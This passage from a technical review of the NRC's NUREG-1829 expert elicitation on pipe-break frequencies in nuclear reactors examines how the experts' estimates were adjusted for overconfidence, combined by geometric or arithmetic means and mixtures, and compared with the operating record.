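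Atwood also considered the split lognormal a reasonable choice. Brothers suggested trying other shapes, including the Weibull and gamma distributions. In its published comparison of means, the NRC tried variants of the lognormal and a "split log-triangular" distribution. It expected any reasonable choice of shape to matter much less than the differences between experts.

### Why the mean depends on the tail

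A few very high possible values can pull the mean far above the median. The NRC's most extreme example is an upper error factor of 1,000, meaning an upper bound 1,000 times the median, which some panelists gave for the largest breaks. In a full lognormal, the mean is then 6,747 times the median, or nearly seven times the expert's upper bound. The mean depends almost entirely on values above that bound, about which the expert gave no information.

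The team therefore cut off the upper tail at the 99.9th percentile and moved the remaining 0.1 percent of the weight to the cut. With *m* as the median, σ_L and σ_U for the lower and upper halves, and Φ(*x*) as the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, the formula is:

- mean = *m* × [A + B + C]
- A = e^(σ_L²/2) × Φ(−σ_L)
- B = e^(σ_U²/2) × [Φ(*t* − σ_U) − Φ(−σ_U)]
- C = [1 − Φ(*t*)] × e^(*t*σ_U)

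Here *t* is 3.09, the 99.9th percentile of the standard normal. A is the contribution from values below the median, B from values between the median and the cut, and C from the weight moved to the cut. A is always less than one half, so the lower bound has very little effect on the mean.

The ratio of the mean to the median depends on where one makes the cut. These figures are for equal upper and lower error factors:

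| Error factor | Full tail | Cut at the 99.9th percentile | Cut at the 98th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 37 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 6,700 | 1,300 | 220 |

The choice has little effect on the mean when the error factor is 10, but it changes the mean by a factor of 30 when the error factor is 1,000. At that error factor, the mean is above the expert's upper bound even with the distribution cut off at the 99.9th percentile.

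Upper error factors were below 20 for almost all the answers in Categories 1 to 3 and below 50 for most of those in Categories 4 to 6. The tail therefore matters for only a few experts, mainly in Categories 5 and 6.

The NRC argued that any cut above the 95th percentile was consistent with the experts' answers, since they had given no information beyond that point. Cutting at the 95th percentile would have treated their upper bounds as absolute limits, contrary to the instructions. The NRC called the 99.9th percentile "reasonably conservative", and it does give higher means than a cut at the 98th. But by the same argument, the NRC could have cut at the 99.99th percentile, which would double the mean for an error factor of 1,000. The mean for the least certain answers therefore depends partly on where the analysts chose to cut. The team calculated the published percentiles without any cut,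 so this choice doesn't affect them.

### Correcting for overconfidence

All of this takes the experts' bounds at face value. If people who mean to give 90 percent ranges actually give ranges that contain the truth 60 percent of the time, their bounds are closer to the 20th and 80th percentiles than to the 5th and 95th. The correction leaves the median alone and widens the range:

- adjusted error factor = (stated error factor)^(1.645 ÷ *k*)

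*k* is the number of standard deviations between the median and the bound at the assumed coverage. It is 0.842 for 60 percent coverage and 0.674 for 50 percent. An error factor of 10 therefore becomes 90 if the true coverage is 60 percent, and about 275 if it is 50 percent. The mean of that answer rises by a factor of about 12 in the first case and about 60 in the second, even with the tail cut.

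The NRC cited earlier research that found coverage of 30 to 70 percent for nominal 90 percent ranges. The team tried five versions of the adjustment. "Blanket" versions treat every expert alike, and "targeted" versions mainly widen the ranges of experts who gave narrow ones. The last column gives the average coverage that each version implies for the nine experts who estimated PWR totals, five of whom were counted as having given narrow ranges.

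| Version | Assumed coverage, narrow ranges | Assumed coverage, wide ranges | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Blanket 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Targeted 1 | 50% | 90% (unchanged) | 68% |
| Targeted 2 | 60% | 80% | 69% |
| Targeted 3 | 60% | 90% (unchanged) | 73% |

(In one chapter the dividing line between narrow and wide is an upper error factor of 20 for Category 6. In another the team sorts experts into bins divided at 10 and 50. This makes the targeted versions hard to reproduce exactly.)

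For PWR breaks above 5,000 gallons per minute, Blanket 1 raised six of the nine experts' means above one in a thousand per year, and three of those above one in a hundred. It also raised some means above their own 95th percentiles. At one in a hundred per year, the 2,647 reactor-years of US operation would have included about 26 such breaks, but none had occurred. In the 2005 draft, the NRC called the increases from blanket adjustments "unsupportable". It rejected every version except Targeted 3 because the others conflicted with operating experience and the base cases.

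This reasoning is sound for small breaks but much weaker for large ones. In Category 6, the typical PWR expert's median was around one in a billion per year, with an upper error factor of about 33. Blanket 1 would raise that factor to roughly 5,000 and put the 95th percentile at about 6 × 10⁻⁶, which is still far too low for the service record to rule out. The base cases are also a poor check, since many of the experts had started from them. For small breaks, the team could have dealt with the conflict by widening the ranges and then updating each distribution with the record of no breaks, which would have removed most of the weight from the impossibly high frequencies.

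### Widening only the narrow ranges

The NRC's summary results use a sixth method, the error-factor adjustment, which works on each expert's total instead of on the separate answers. For each LOCA category, plant type and age, the team took the geometric mean of the experts' error factors (the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers) and raised any lower error factor to that mean. The geometric mean of the upper error factors for PWRs was 5 in Category 1 and 33 in Category 6, so the adjustment allows for more uncertainty about larger breaks.

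The table shows the factor by which each adjustment raised the panel's combined estimates. In each cell, the first number is for Targeted 3 and the second is for the error-factor adjustment.

| LOCA category | BWR mean | BWR 95th percentile | PWR mean | PWR 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 / 1.2 | 2.1 / 1.3 | 2.1 / 1.1 | 2.1 / 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.0 / 1.2 | 2.1 / 1.3 | 3.3 / 1.4 | 2.9 / 1.6 |
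| 3 | 2.2 / 1.2 | 2.2 / 1.3 | 3.8 / 1.3 | 3.0 / 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.9 / 1.2 | 2.5 / 1.3 | 3.8 / 1.3 | 3.0 / 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.8 / 1.3 | 2.4 / 1.5 | 3.8 / 1.8 | 3.0 / 2.0 |
| 6 | 2.3 / 1.9 | 2.3 / 2.2 | 5.3 / 1.9 | 3.3 / 2.0 |

The error-factor adjustment is the milder of the two everywhere, and it never raises a mean by more than a factor of two.

The NRC left wide ranges alone because the training had warned panelists about overconfidence, and those who gave wide ranges might already have corrected for it. A range much narrower than everyone else's was suspicious. The NRC preferred the error-factor method because nobody had to choose which experts to adjust or by how much. Brothers had objected to such choices in the targeted adjustments, calling the adjustments "too serendipitous" and closer to fitting the data than to following a rule.

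The training exercise partly supports the size of Targeted 3. About 71 percent of the ranges for ratios contained the truth, close to the 73 percent average that Targeted 3 implies. But the result fits 71 percent coverage for everybody just as well as it fits lower coverage among the people who gave narrow ranges. If coverage was 71 percent for everybody, the experts with wide ranges should be adjusted too, and every error factor of 10 should become about 36, which would raise the mean of such an answer almost fourfold. The team never tried a blanket adjustment that mild. The NRC also didn't show that the people who gave the narrowest ranges in the exercise missed most often, which it needed to do to support its choice.

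Another weakness of the error-factor adjustment is that it measures each expert against the rest of the panel. If every expert had given a range half as wide on the logarithmic scale, the geometric mean would have shrunk too, and the method would have detected no more overconfidence. It can also widen the range of an expert who has good reason to be more certain. The adjustment roughly matches the training results in some cases. For example, raising a Category 6 error factor from 10 to 33 is equivalent to assuming 72 percent coverage. But experts already at 33 or above get no correction, so across the panel the method assumes better calibration than the training exercise showed.

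Brothers thought it might be better not to adjust the ranges at all. He cited the panelists' knowledge of their field and pointed out that asking for ratios and probing answers in an interview can both reduce overconfidence. He also acknowledged that the research on overconfidence is inconsistent. In *Revised Draft NUREG Report* (2005), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the NRC's chairman that there were many ways to adjust expert opinions for bias and no consensus on how best to process those opinions.

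Members of that committee had been more skeptical at the November 2004 meeting. Graham Wallis said that experts typically "think that they know more than they really know", according to the NRC transcript. George Apostolakis, who was chairing, said that published break frequencies seemed to change every few years, which added an uncertainty nobody could really quantify. Tregoning replied that the study was only the third major evaluation since the 1970s.

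## Combining experts who differ by orders of magnitude

The NRC's team had total break frequencies from each panelist who had answered enough questions, eight for BWRs and nine for PWRs. For the largest PWR breaks, the highest of the nine panelists' medians was about ten million times the lowest. The NRC combined the estimates with a geometric mean and found that this choice affected the results more than any other in the analysis. An ordinary average would have made the mean frequency of the largest PWR breaks about fifty times as high.

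### How far apart the panelists were

These figures are for plants at 25 years. The last column comes from a confidence interval that the NRC calculated for the group's median.

| Break | Highest panelist's median ÷ lowest | Top ÷ bottom of 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| BWR Category 1 | 30 | 7 |
| BWR Category 3 | 600 | 22 |
| BWR Category 4 | over 1,700 | 46 |
| PWR Category 1 | 8 | 3 |
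| PWR Categories 2 to 4 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 30 to 40 |
| PWR Category 5 | about 100,000 | 400 |
| PWR Category 6 | about 10,000,000 | 1,300 |

The panelists agreed most closely about Category 1 breaks in PWRs. Nearly all of them expected steam generator tube ruptures to cause most of these breaks, and they could start their estimates from the record of past ruptures.

Much of the BWR spread comes from Panelist C, who expected stress corrosion in the recirculation pipes to cause Category 4 breaks almost as often as Category 1 breaks. The others also considered these pipes important, but they expected big breaks to be much rarer than small ones. C's median for Category 4 was higher than many of the others' 95th percentiles.

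For PWRs, the estimates are spread more evenly until the largest sizes. In Category 6, Panelist J's 95th percentile is below everyone else's 5th percentile, and Panelist A's median is above everyone else's 95th. Excluding J, the highest median is 4,000 times the lowest, and excluding A as well reduces that ratio to 100. J's estimates are lower partly because J counted only fatigue in vessels and other non-piping components.

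Other differences in scope probably added to the spread. The NRC says in its appendices that panelists estimating break frequencies for PWR vessels, pumps and valves tended to concentrate on the few failures each found most credible. Their mid values for Category 4 breaks in these components spanned almost five orders of magnitude.

The panelists mostly agreed on which parts and which kinds of damage matter, but their frequency estimates still differed by orders of magnitude. The NRC attributed the differences in Categories 5 and 6 mainly to the difficulty of estimating very rare events. The panelists' agreement about causes therefore gives little reassurance about their frequency estimates.

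### Disagreement and individual uncertainty

Each panelist also gave a range. For Category 6 breaks in PWRs, the 5th and 95th percentiles were about two orders of magnitude apart for Panelists A, B, H and L, and more than four for C, E and J. This individual uncertainty is separate from panel diversity, the spread between panelists. Panelist A was among the most certain and also among the furthest from the others, so A's range alone doesn't show how much the panelists disagreed.

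To measure panel diversity, the NRC assumed that each panelist's estimate was the true value multiplied by a random error. It assumed that the errors followed a lognormal distribution and had no shared bias. The 95 percent confidence interval is then:

- ln(true value) = average of the logarithms ± *t* × *s* ÷ √*n*

Here *n* is the number of panelists, *s* is the standard deviation of the logarithms of their estimates, and *t* comes from a standard statistical table (2.31 for nine people). For the Category 6 median in PWRs, the published interval of 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹ to 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ implies that *s* is about two orders of magnitude.

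The √*n* is a weakness because it assumes that the experts' errors are independent. If 36 people had given estimates with the same spread, the top of the interval would be only about 23 times the bottom, instead of 1,300 times. But if all 36 had relied on the same base case and it was a hundred times too low, the interval would shrink just as much, around the wrong value. The interval shows how precisely the panel locates the middle of expert opinion, which matches the true frequency only if that opinion is unbiased.

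### Three ways to combine estimates

The NRC compared three main rules:

- geometric mean = (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ)^(1/*n*)
- arithmetic mean = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) ÷ *n*
- mixture distribution: the group's probability that the frequency is below *x* = the average of the experts' probabilities that it is below *x*

The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the estimates, so it averages orders of magnitude. Suppose five experts estimate 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. The geometric mean is 10⁻⁷, the middle estimate. The arithmetic mean is 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, and 90 percent of it comes from the highest estimate.

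If that expert changes the estimate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, the geometric mean rises by a factor of 1.6 and the arithmetic mean by a factor of 9. If instead the lowest expert changes from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁴, the geometric mean falls by a factor of 10 and the arithmetic mean hardly changes. The arithmetic mean is very sensitive to high outliers and almost insensitive to low ones, while the geometric mean responds moderately to both.

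A mixture uses whole distributions. It is equivalent to picking one of the experts at random and then drawing a frequency from that expert's distribution. If the five estimates are medians and each expert has an error factor of 10, the three rules give:

| Rule | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
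| Arithmetic mean | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Mixture | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

The range from the geometric mean is exactly as wide as a single expert's range, and would be the same width if all five experts had agreed. The lowest and highest experts' medians fall outside it. The mixture's range is about 700 times wider because it includes the disagreement among experts. The chance of a frequency above 10⁻⁶ is 5 percent under the geometric mean and 30 percent under the mixture.

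Brothers describes the choice as whether to average the experts' cumulative distributions vertically or horizontally. A mixture averages vertically, by averaging the probabilities that the experts give for each frequency. The NRC's method averages horizontally, by averaging the frequencies that the experts give for each percentile. He thinks the better choice depends on whether the result should include the differences between experts as well as the uncertainty each expresses.

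The NRC took the geometric mean of the panelists' totals. It also tried combining the estimates for pipes and other components separately and adding the two results, but this usually changed the estimates by less than a factor of two. Using the totals was safer because panelists had distinguished pipes from other components in different ways.

### The group results

The NRC's summary estimates, in breaks per reactor per calendar year at 25 years, include the error-factor adjustment for overconfidence:

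| Break | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWR Category 1 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻³ |
| BWR Category 2 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| BWR Category 3 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| BWR Category 4 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| BWR Category 5 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
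| BWR Category 6 | 6.3 × 10⁻¹² | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| PWR Category 1 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 7.3 × 10⁻³ | 2.3 × 10⁻² |
| PWR Category 2 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻³ |
| PWR Category 3 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| PWR Category 4 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| PWR Category 5 | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
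| PWR Category 6 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

The next table compares them with the alternatives for selected categories. The arithmetic mean and the mixture share a column because the mean of a mixture is always the arithmetic mean of the experts' means.

| Break | Mean: geometric | Mean: arithmetic or mixture | 95th percentile: geometric | 95th percentile: arithmetic | 95th percentile: mixture |
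|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWR Category 1 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 2.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.4 × 10⁻³ | 5.3 × 10⁻³ |
| BWR Category 4 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| BWR Category 5 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| PWR Category 1 | 7.3 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 2.3 × 10⁻² | 3.6 × 10⁻² | 3.5 × 10⁻² |
| PWR Category 3 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
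| PWR Category 5 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| PWR Category 6 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Where the panel had data and agreed, the choice of rule for combining estimates hardly matters. In BWR Category 4, it changes the mean by a factor of 36, almost entirely because of Panelist C. The arithmetic mean there is essentially C's estimate for the recirculation pipes divided by eight. The arithmetic mean for BWRs falls only from 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ in Category 2 to 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ in Category 4, then drops by a factor of nearly fifty in Category 5. No physical process that most of the panel believed in would produce a curve of that shape.

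C's estimates reverse the predicted effect of aging in the arithmetic mean. Between 25 and 40 years, the geometric mean for BWR Category 4 rises from 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ to 9.4 × 10⁻⁶, while the arithmetic mean falls from 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. The other panelists' estimates were too low to produce a fall that large, so C's estimate must have fallen.

The overconfidence adjustment widened the gap between the rules in PWR Category 6. Panelist A's median there was close to A's 95th percentile, so A thought the true frequency was unlikely to be much higher. The adjustment widened A's narrow upper range to match the panel's typical one. This roughly doubled the geometric mean of the panelists' means but almost quadrupled the arithmetic mean, from 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. The arithmetic result for the largest PWR breaks therefore depends mostly on A's estimate, which the analysts had widened beyond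 the range A gave.

The geometric mean has a milder version of the same problem. The published averages imply Category 6 medians of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ for Panelist A and 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ for Panelist J. Leaving out J alone would raise the group's median from 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ to about 4 × 10⁻⁹, and leaving out A alone would lower it to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Leaving out both gives about 2 × 10⁻⁹, because their effects nearly cancel. The NRC had worried that J would pull the result down, and was reassured when a geometric mean without the highest and lowest values was about the same. That agreement was partly luck, because extreme estimates don't always offset each other. In BWR Category 6, two very low estimates had no high counterpart, and the geometric mean of the panelists' means was about a fifth of their median.

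### Group figures that don't add up

The NRC combined each of the four statistics separately. The group's 95th percentile is the geometric mean of the panelists' 95th percentiles, its mean is the geometric mean of their means, and so on. The four figures in a table row therefore don't describe a single probability distribution.

If two experts both give a median of 10⁻⁷, one with an error factor of 3 and the other with an error factor of 100, taking the geometric mean of each percentile gives a median of 10⁻⁷ and an error factor of 17. A lognormal distribution with those percentiles has a mean of 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, but the geometric mean of the two experts' means is 7.9 × 10⁻⁷. The discrepancy was smaller in the actual results. When the NRC calculated the group mean from the combined percentiles instead, it was less than 40 percent lower.

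The larger problem is that the geometric mean of the panelists' totals doesn't equal the sum of the geometric means of the parts. For Category 1 breaks in PWRs, the group mean is 7.3 × 10⁻³ for all causes and 3.7 × 10⁻³ for steam generator tubes. Subtracting gives 3.6 × 10⁻³ for everything else. But when the NRC subtracted the tube frequency from each panelist's total before combining the results, it got 1.9 × 10⁻³. Part of the difference comes from the overconfidence adjustment, which isn't additive either. For the same reason, subtracting one size category's mean from another's is exact for a single panelist but only approximate for the group.

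The geometric mean of several experts' means is an awkward input for a risk model, because the model needs an expected frequency and the geometric mean isn't the expected value of any distribution the panel believed.

### The case for the geometric mean

The NRC wanted an estimate from the middle of the group, reasoning that people who individually know little about a quantity can be surprisingly accurate as a group. It took this observation from James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds*. It argued that the panelists were in much the same position as people answering almanac questions. The panelists knew about cracks and metals, but the NRC had asked them for percentiles of the frequency of events that nobody had seen.

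At a November 2007 hearing, Lee Abramson told the agency's advisory committee that the empirical evidence favors the middle of the group over an extreme (transcript of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability and PRA Subcommittee* (2007)). The panel's own training exercise adds little to that evidence because the typical answer was wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and with errors of that size the arithmetic and geometric means differ by only about 20 percent. The exercise can't show which mean is closer to the truth when estimates differ by factors of thousands or millions.

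Brothers made a practical argument using an example in which five experts give estimates close to 10⁻⁶ and a sixth gives 10⁻⁴. The arithmetic mean is 1.75 × 10⁻⁵, about fifteen times the highest of the five similar estimates, while the geometric mean is 2.25 × 10⁻⁶. He thought a group estimate should reflect the majority and make some allowance for the minority, and that letting one or two people dominate the calculation was as bad as letting them dominate a discussion. He also doubted that all the panelists were equally expert on every question, which weakens the argument for giving an outlier's estimate full weight.

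The Westinghouse Owners Group, which represents plant operators, made a similar point in a public comment. In its example, nine people estimate the ratio of a frequency to a baseline. One says 0.01, two say 0.1, three say 1, two say 10 and one says 100. The geometric mean is 1 and the arithmetic mean is 13.7. The NRC noted in its reply that 13.7 is higher than all but one of the nine answers.

The decision analysts von Winterfeldt and Edwards give similar advice in a standard textbook. They generally recommend averaging probabilities, but for very low probabilities they prefer averaging the logarithms of the odds, which is then practically the same as taking a geometric mean. The NRC had also used medians in earlier studies where experts differed by several orders of magnitude.

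The agency also noted that its results were comparable to the 1999 estimates in NUREG/CR-5750. This is weak support, because the two studies used very different methods and Robert Tregoning himself called the agreement "somewhat serendipitous" in the NRC transcript of the 2004 hearing.

Galyean thought that even the geometric-mean results were too high. In a public comment he objected to "creeping conservatism". The analysts had read his and others' best estimates as medians, calculated higher means from them, and then widened some of the ranges, which raised the means again. He said that more than one panelist had viewed this with dismay, though he expected a different approach to lower the results by less than a factor of ten. The NRC replied that it had never asked for best estimates, only for medians, with the truth equally likely to fall on either side. That answers the complaint about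 how the analysts read the numbers, but some panelists may still have given something other than a median.

### The case for the arithmetic mean and the mixture

George Apostolakis, who chaired the 2007 hearing, was not persuaded by Tregoning's argument that the geometric mean suited the study's aims because it was closest to the panel's median. He called this "really a tautology", since the conclusion follows once one decides that the aim is to find the median. He pointed out that NUREG-1150, the agency's 1990 study of severe accidents at five plants, had used the arithmetic mean, and he thought the preference for the middle was a matter of aesthetics (Nuclear Regulatory Commission transcript).

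The agency was also unclear about its aim. When another committee member, William Shack, described the result as a consensus, Tregoning replied that "the goal was never to develop a consensus", because nobody had asked the panelists to reach one. But in its written reply to the Westinghouse group, the NRC defended the geometric mean as serving the "objective of developing a consensus group estimate".

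NUREG-1150 had followed a different principle, that combining experts' estimates should preserve the uncertainty between their differing views. The five-expert example shows the strength of this principle. If each expert is equally likely to be right, there is a 20 percent chance that the frequency is 10⁻⁵, and that possibility alone contributes 2 × 10⁻⁶ to the expected frequency. Someone who uses 10⁻⁷ as the expected frequency is implicitly giving the expert who estimated 10⁻⁵ no more than a 1 percent chance of being right.

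There may be good reasons to discount an outlying expert's estimate. The expert may have misunderstood the question, or may be the only one who doesn't know about a repair. But the geometric mean discounts the estimate whether or not such a reason exists, and discounts it more the further it is from the others. Brothers acknowledged that using the lower number avoids needless cost only "assuming the outlier was an anomaly", which is the point in dispute.

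The opposing objection is that a mixture gives an outlier a full share of the probability, also regardless of the expert's reasons. The NRC derived the mixture by treating the panel as a random sample of all experts, although it had picked the panel for balance. If C's opinion about recirculation pipes is much rarer among specialists than one in eight, the mixture gives it too much weight. But the confidence interval around the geometric mean depends on a similar sampling assumption, so this isn't a reason to prefer either rule.

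Galyean argued that no single true frequency exists, because plants differ in design, age and maintenance. The NRC answered that the panel was estimating an average for the fleet. The arithmetic mean is correct for plants, because the expected number of breaks in the fleet is the sum of the expected numbers at each plant. If nine plants have a frequency of 10⁻⁷ and a tenth has 10⁻⁵, the fleet average is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, and the geometric mean of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ would underpredict breaks by a factor of seven. This reasoning does not carry over directly to experts, who are giving rival answers to one question. But to the extent that panelists disagreed because they had different plants in mind, the arithmetic mean is the right way to combine their estimates.

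The mixture also has less of a drawback than its critics suggest, because it locates the middle of the group about as well as the geometric mean does. Its medians are within about a factor of two of the geometric-mean medians in every category. For PWR Category 6, its median is 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ and its mean is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. The mean is much larger because most of the panel considered such a break extremely unlikely, and nearly all of the expected frequency comes from the chance that they are wrong.

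The argument for arithmetic averaging is stronger when a risk model needs an expected frequency, but the geometric mean or the median better describes what a typical panelist thought. There is little reason to take the arithmetic mean of the panelists' medians. In PWR Category 6 that gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is higher than every panelist's median except A's and isn't the median of the mixture.

### What theory can settle

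According to Brothers, statisticians take two broad approaches to combining probabilities. One starts from axioms that a sensible rule should satisfy. For example, the unanimity principle requires that if all the experts give the same probability, the group gives it too. The compromise principle requires the group's probability to be within the range of the individual ones. Arithmetic and geometric means both satisfy these principles, so the principles give no reason to choose one mean over the other.

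An arithmetic average gives the same total whether one adds up the parts of a problem before or after combining the experts' estimates. The geometric mean does not, which is partly why the frequencies for tube ruptures and other Category 1 breaks don't sum to the total.

The other approach is Bayesian and treats the experts' answers as data. Clemen and Winkler show that this can violate both principles for good reason. Suppose the prior probability of rain is 50 percent, and two forecasters with independent evidence each say 55 percent. The combined probability is then 60 percent, and with ten such forecasters it is about 90 percent, because each one adds evidence for rain. If all ten looked at the same weather map, the combined probability should stay near 55 percent.

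Like the forecasters who shared a map, the pipe panel's members had the same base cases and much of the same professional background. Averaging their estimates is reasonable because their agreement shouldn't push the answer beyond what any of them believes. A full Bayesian treatment would need an estimate of how strongly their errors were correlated, and nobody had one.

The statistician Robert Winkler concluded that the search for an all-purpose objective rule "is futile", and Brothers quoted him in support of the agency's compromise. The remark supports the freedom to choose a rule, but it would support a different choice equally well.

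### Weighting experts by performance

All three rules weighted every panelist equally. Abramson's view that weighting by expertise would make little difference is roughly true for the geometric mean. Dropping Panelist C would only halve the group's median for BWR Category 4, but it would cut the arithmetic mean by more than a factor of ten. C's weight would have to fall from 12.5 percent to below about 0.4 percent to bring the mixture's mean in that category down to the geometric-mean figure.

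The best-known method of setting such weights is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke described in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). It works like this:

1. Experts answer "seed" questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers and the experts don't. For each question they give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile.
2. The analyst counts how often the truth falls into each of the four intervals that these numbers create. A well-calibrated expert should have about 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the answers in them.
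3. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have done at least as badly by chance.
4. The information score is higher for experts who give narrower ranges.
5. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration is below a cutoff get no weight. The group result is a mixture using these weights.

For the third step, the analyst calculates 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s* ÷ *p*), where *N* is the number of questions, *s* is the observed share in an interval and *p* is the expected share, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Suppose two experts answer ten questions. The first has 1, 4, 5 and 0 answers in the four intervals and gets a calibration score of 0.68. The second gives ranges that are much too narrow, so the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3 and the score is 0.002. Even if the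 second expert has double the information score because of those ranges, the first gets more than 99 percent of the weight.

This would have answered part of the objection to mixtures, because an outlying panelist's influence would have depended on performance. It would also have measured overconfidence directly, whereas the NRC had to infer it by comparing each panelist's range with the others'.

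The agency couldn't have used the training exercise to set the weights, because the exercise's questions were about men's health. It would have needed perhaps ten or more questions about pipes, such as how many through-wall cracks plants in another country had found in a given system over a given period, or how deep a crack proved to be when engineers cut it out. Lydell's proprietary database of pipe failures could have provided many of these questions, because the other panelists hadn't seen it, though Lydell would have needed different ones.

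Every panelist would also have had to give complete ranges, which many did not do on the real questions. The agency would have had to accept giving little or no weight to some panelists, though it had chosen them to balance industry and regulators.

The more serious limitation is that no seed question could have been about a large break in a coolant pipe, because none had happened. Someone who is good at estimating leaks may be no better than anyone else at judging how often a leak becomes a break, which is the judgment on which the panelists differed most. Performance weights would have been most trustworthy for small breaks, where the choice of rule matters least. They would still have helped for large breaks if calibration on leaks carries over even partly, but the study offers no evidence on whether it does.

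### No single set of estimates

Brothers also mentions leaving the experts' answers uncombined and testing whether the decision changes from one expert to another, which the risk analysts Morgan and Henrion recommend when experts can't agree. If a decision depended on whether large PWR breaks are rarer than one in a million per year, this test would show the panel's disagreement, because Panelist A's median is above that frequency and everyone else's is below it.

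The NRC declined to recommend any single set of frequencies for all uses, because the results depended so much on the method of combining the experts' estimates. It told users to consider the purpose and context of each application. The staff who later chose the transition break size looked at the full range of results. According to the NRC's reply to the Westinghouse group, the advisory committee had taken the same position in a letter of 20 December 2007. The final publication nevertheless labels the adjusted geometric-mean figures the "summary estimates" and presents the arithmetic-mean and mixture results as sensitivity studies.

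## Checking the estimates against the record and updating them

Most of the panel's estimates concern breaks that have never happened, so the service record can't show which way of combining them is right. In 2008 the NRC compared the estimates directly with the record for Category 1 breaks, the only category where it could, and also compared its results with the 1999 study NUREG/CR-5750. Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues (2025) revisited the results for the agency in *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates*, using a newer fracture-mechanics code and twenty more years of experience.

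### Small breaks

The NRC counted, up to December 2006, breaks at US plants that leaked more than 100 gallons per minute. It multiplied the frequencies by 0.8 to convert them from per reactor-year of operation to per calendar year.

| Category 1 breaks | Events on record | Frequency from the record | Panel's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWR, all | 0 in 1,023 reactor-years | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
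| PWR, all | 9 in 1,986 reactor-years | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 7.3 × 10⁻³ |
| PWR, steam generator tubes | 8 in 1,986 reactor-years | 3.2 × 10⁻³ | 3.7 × 10⁻³ |
| PWR, everything else | 1 in 1,986 reactor-years | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁻³ |

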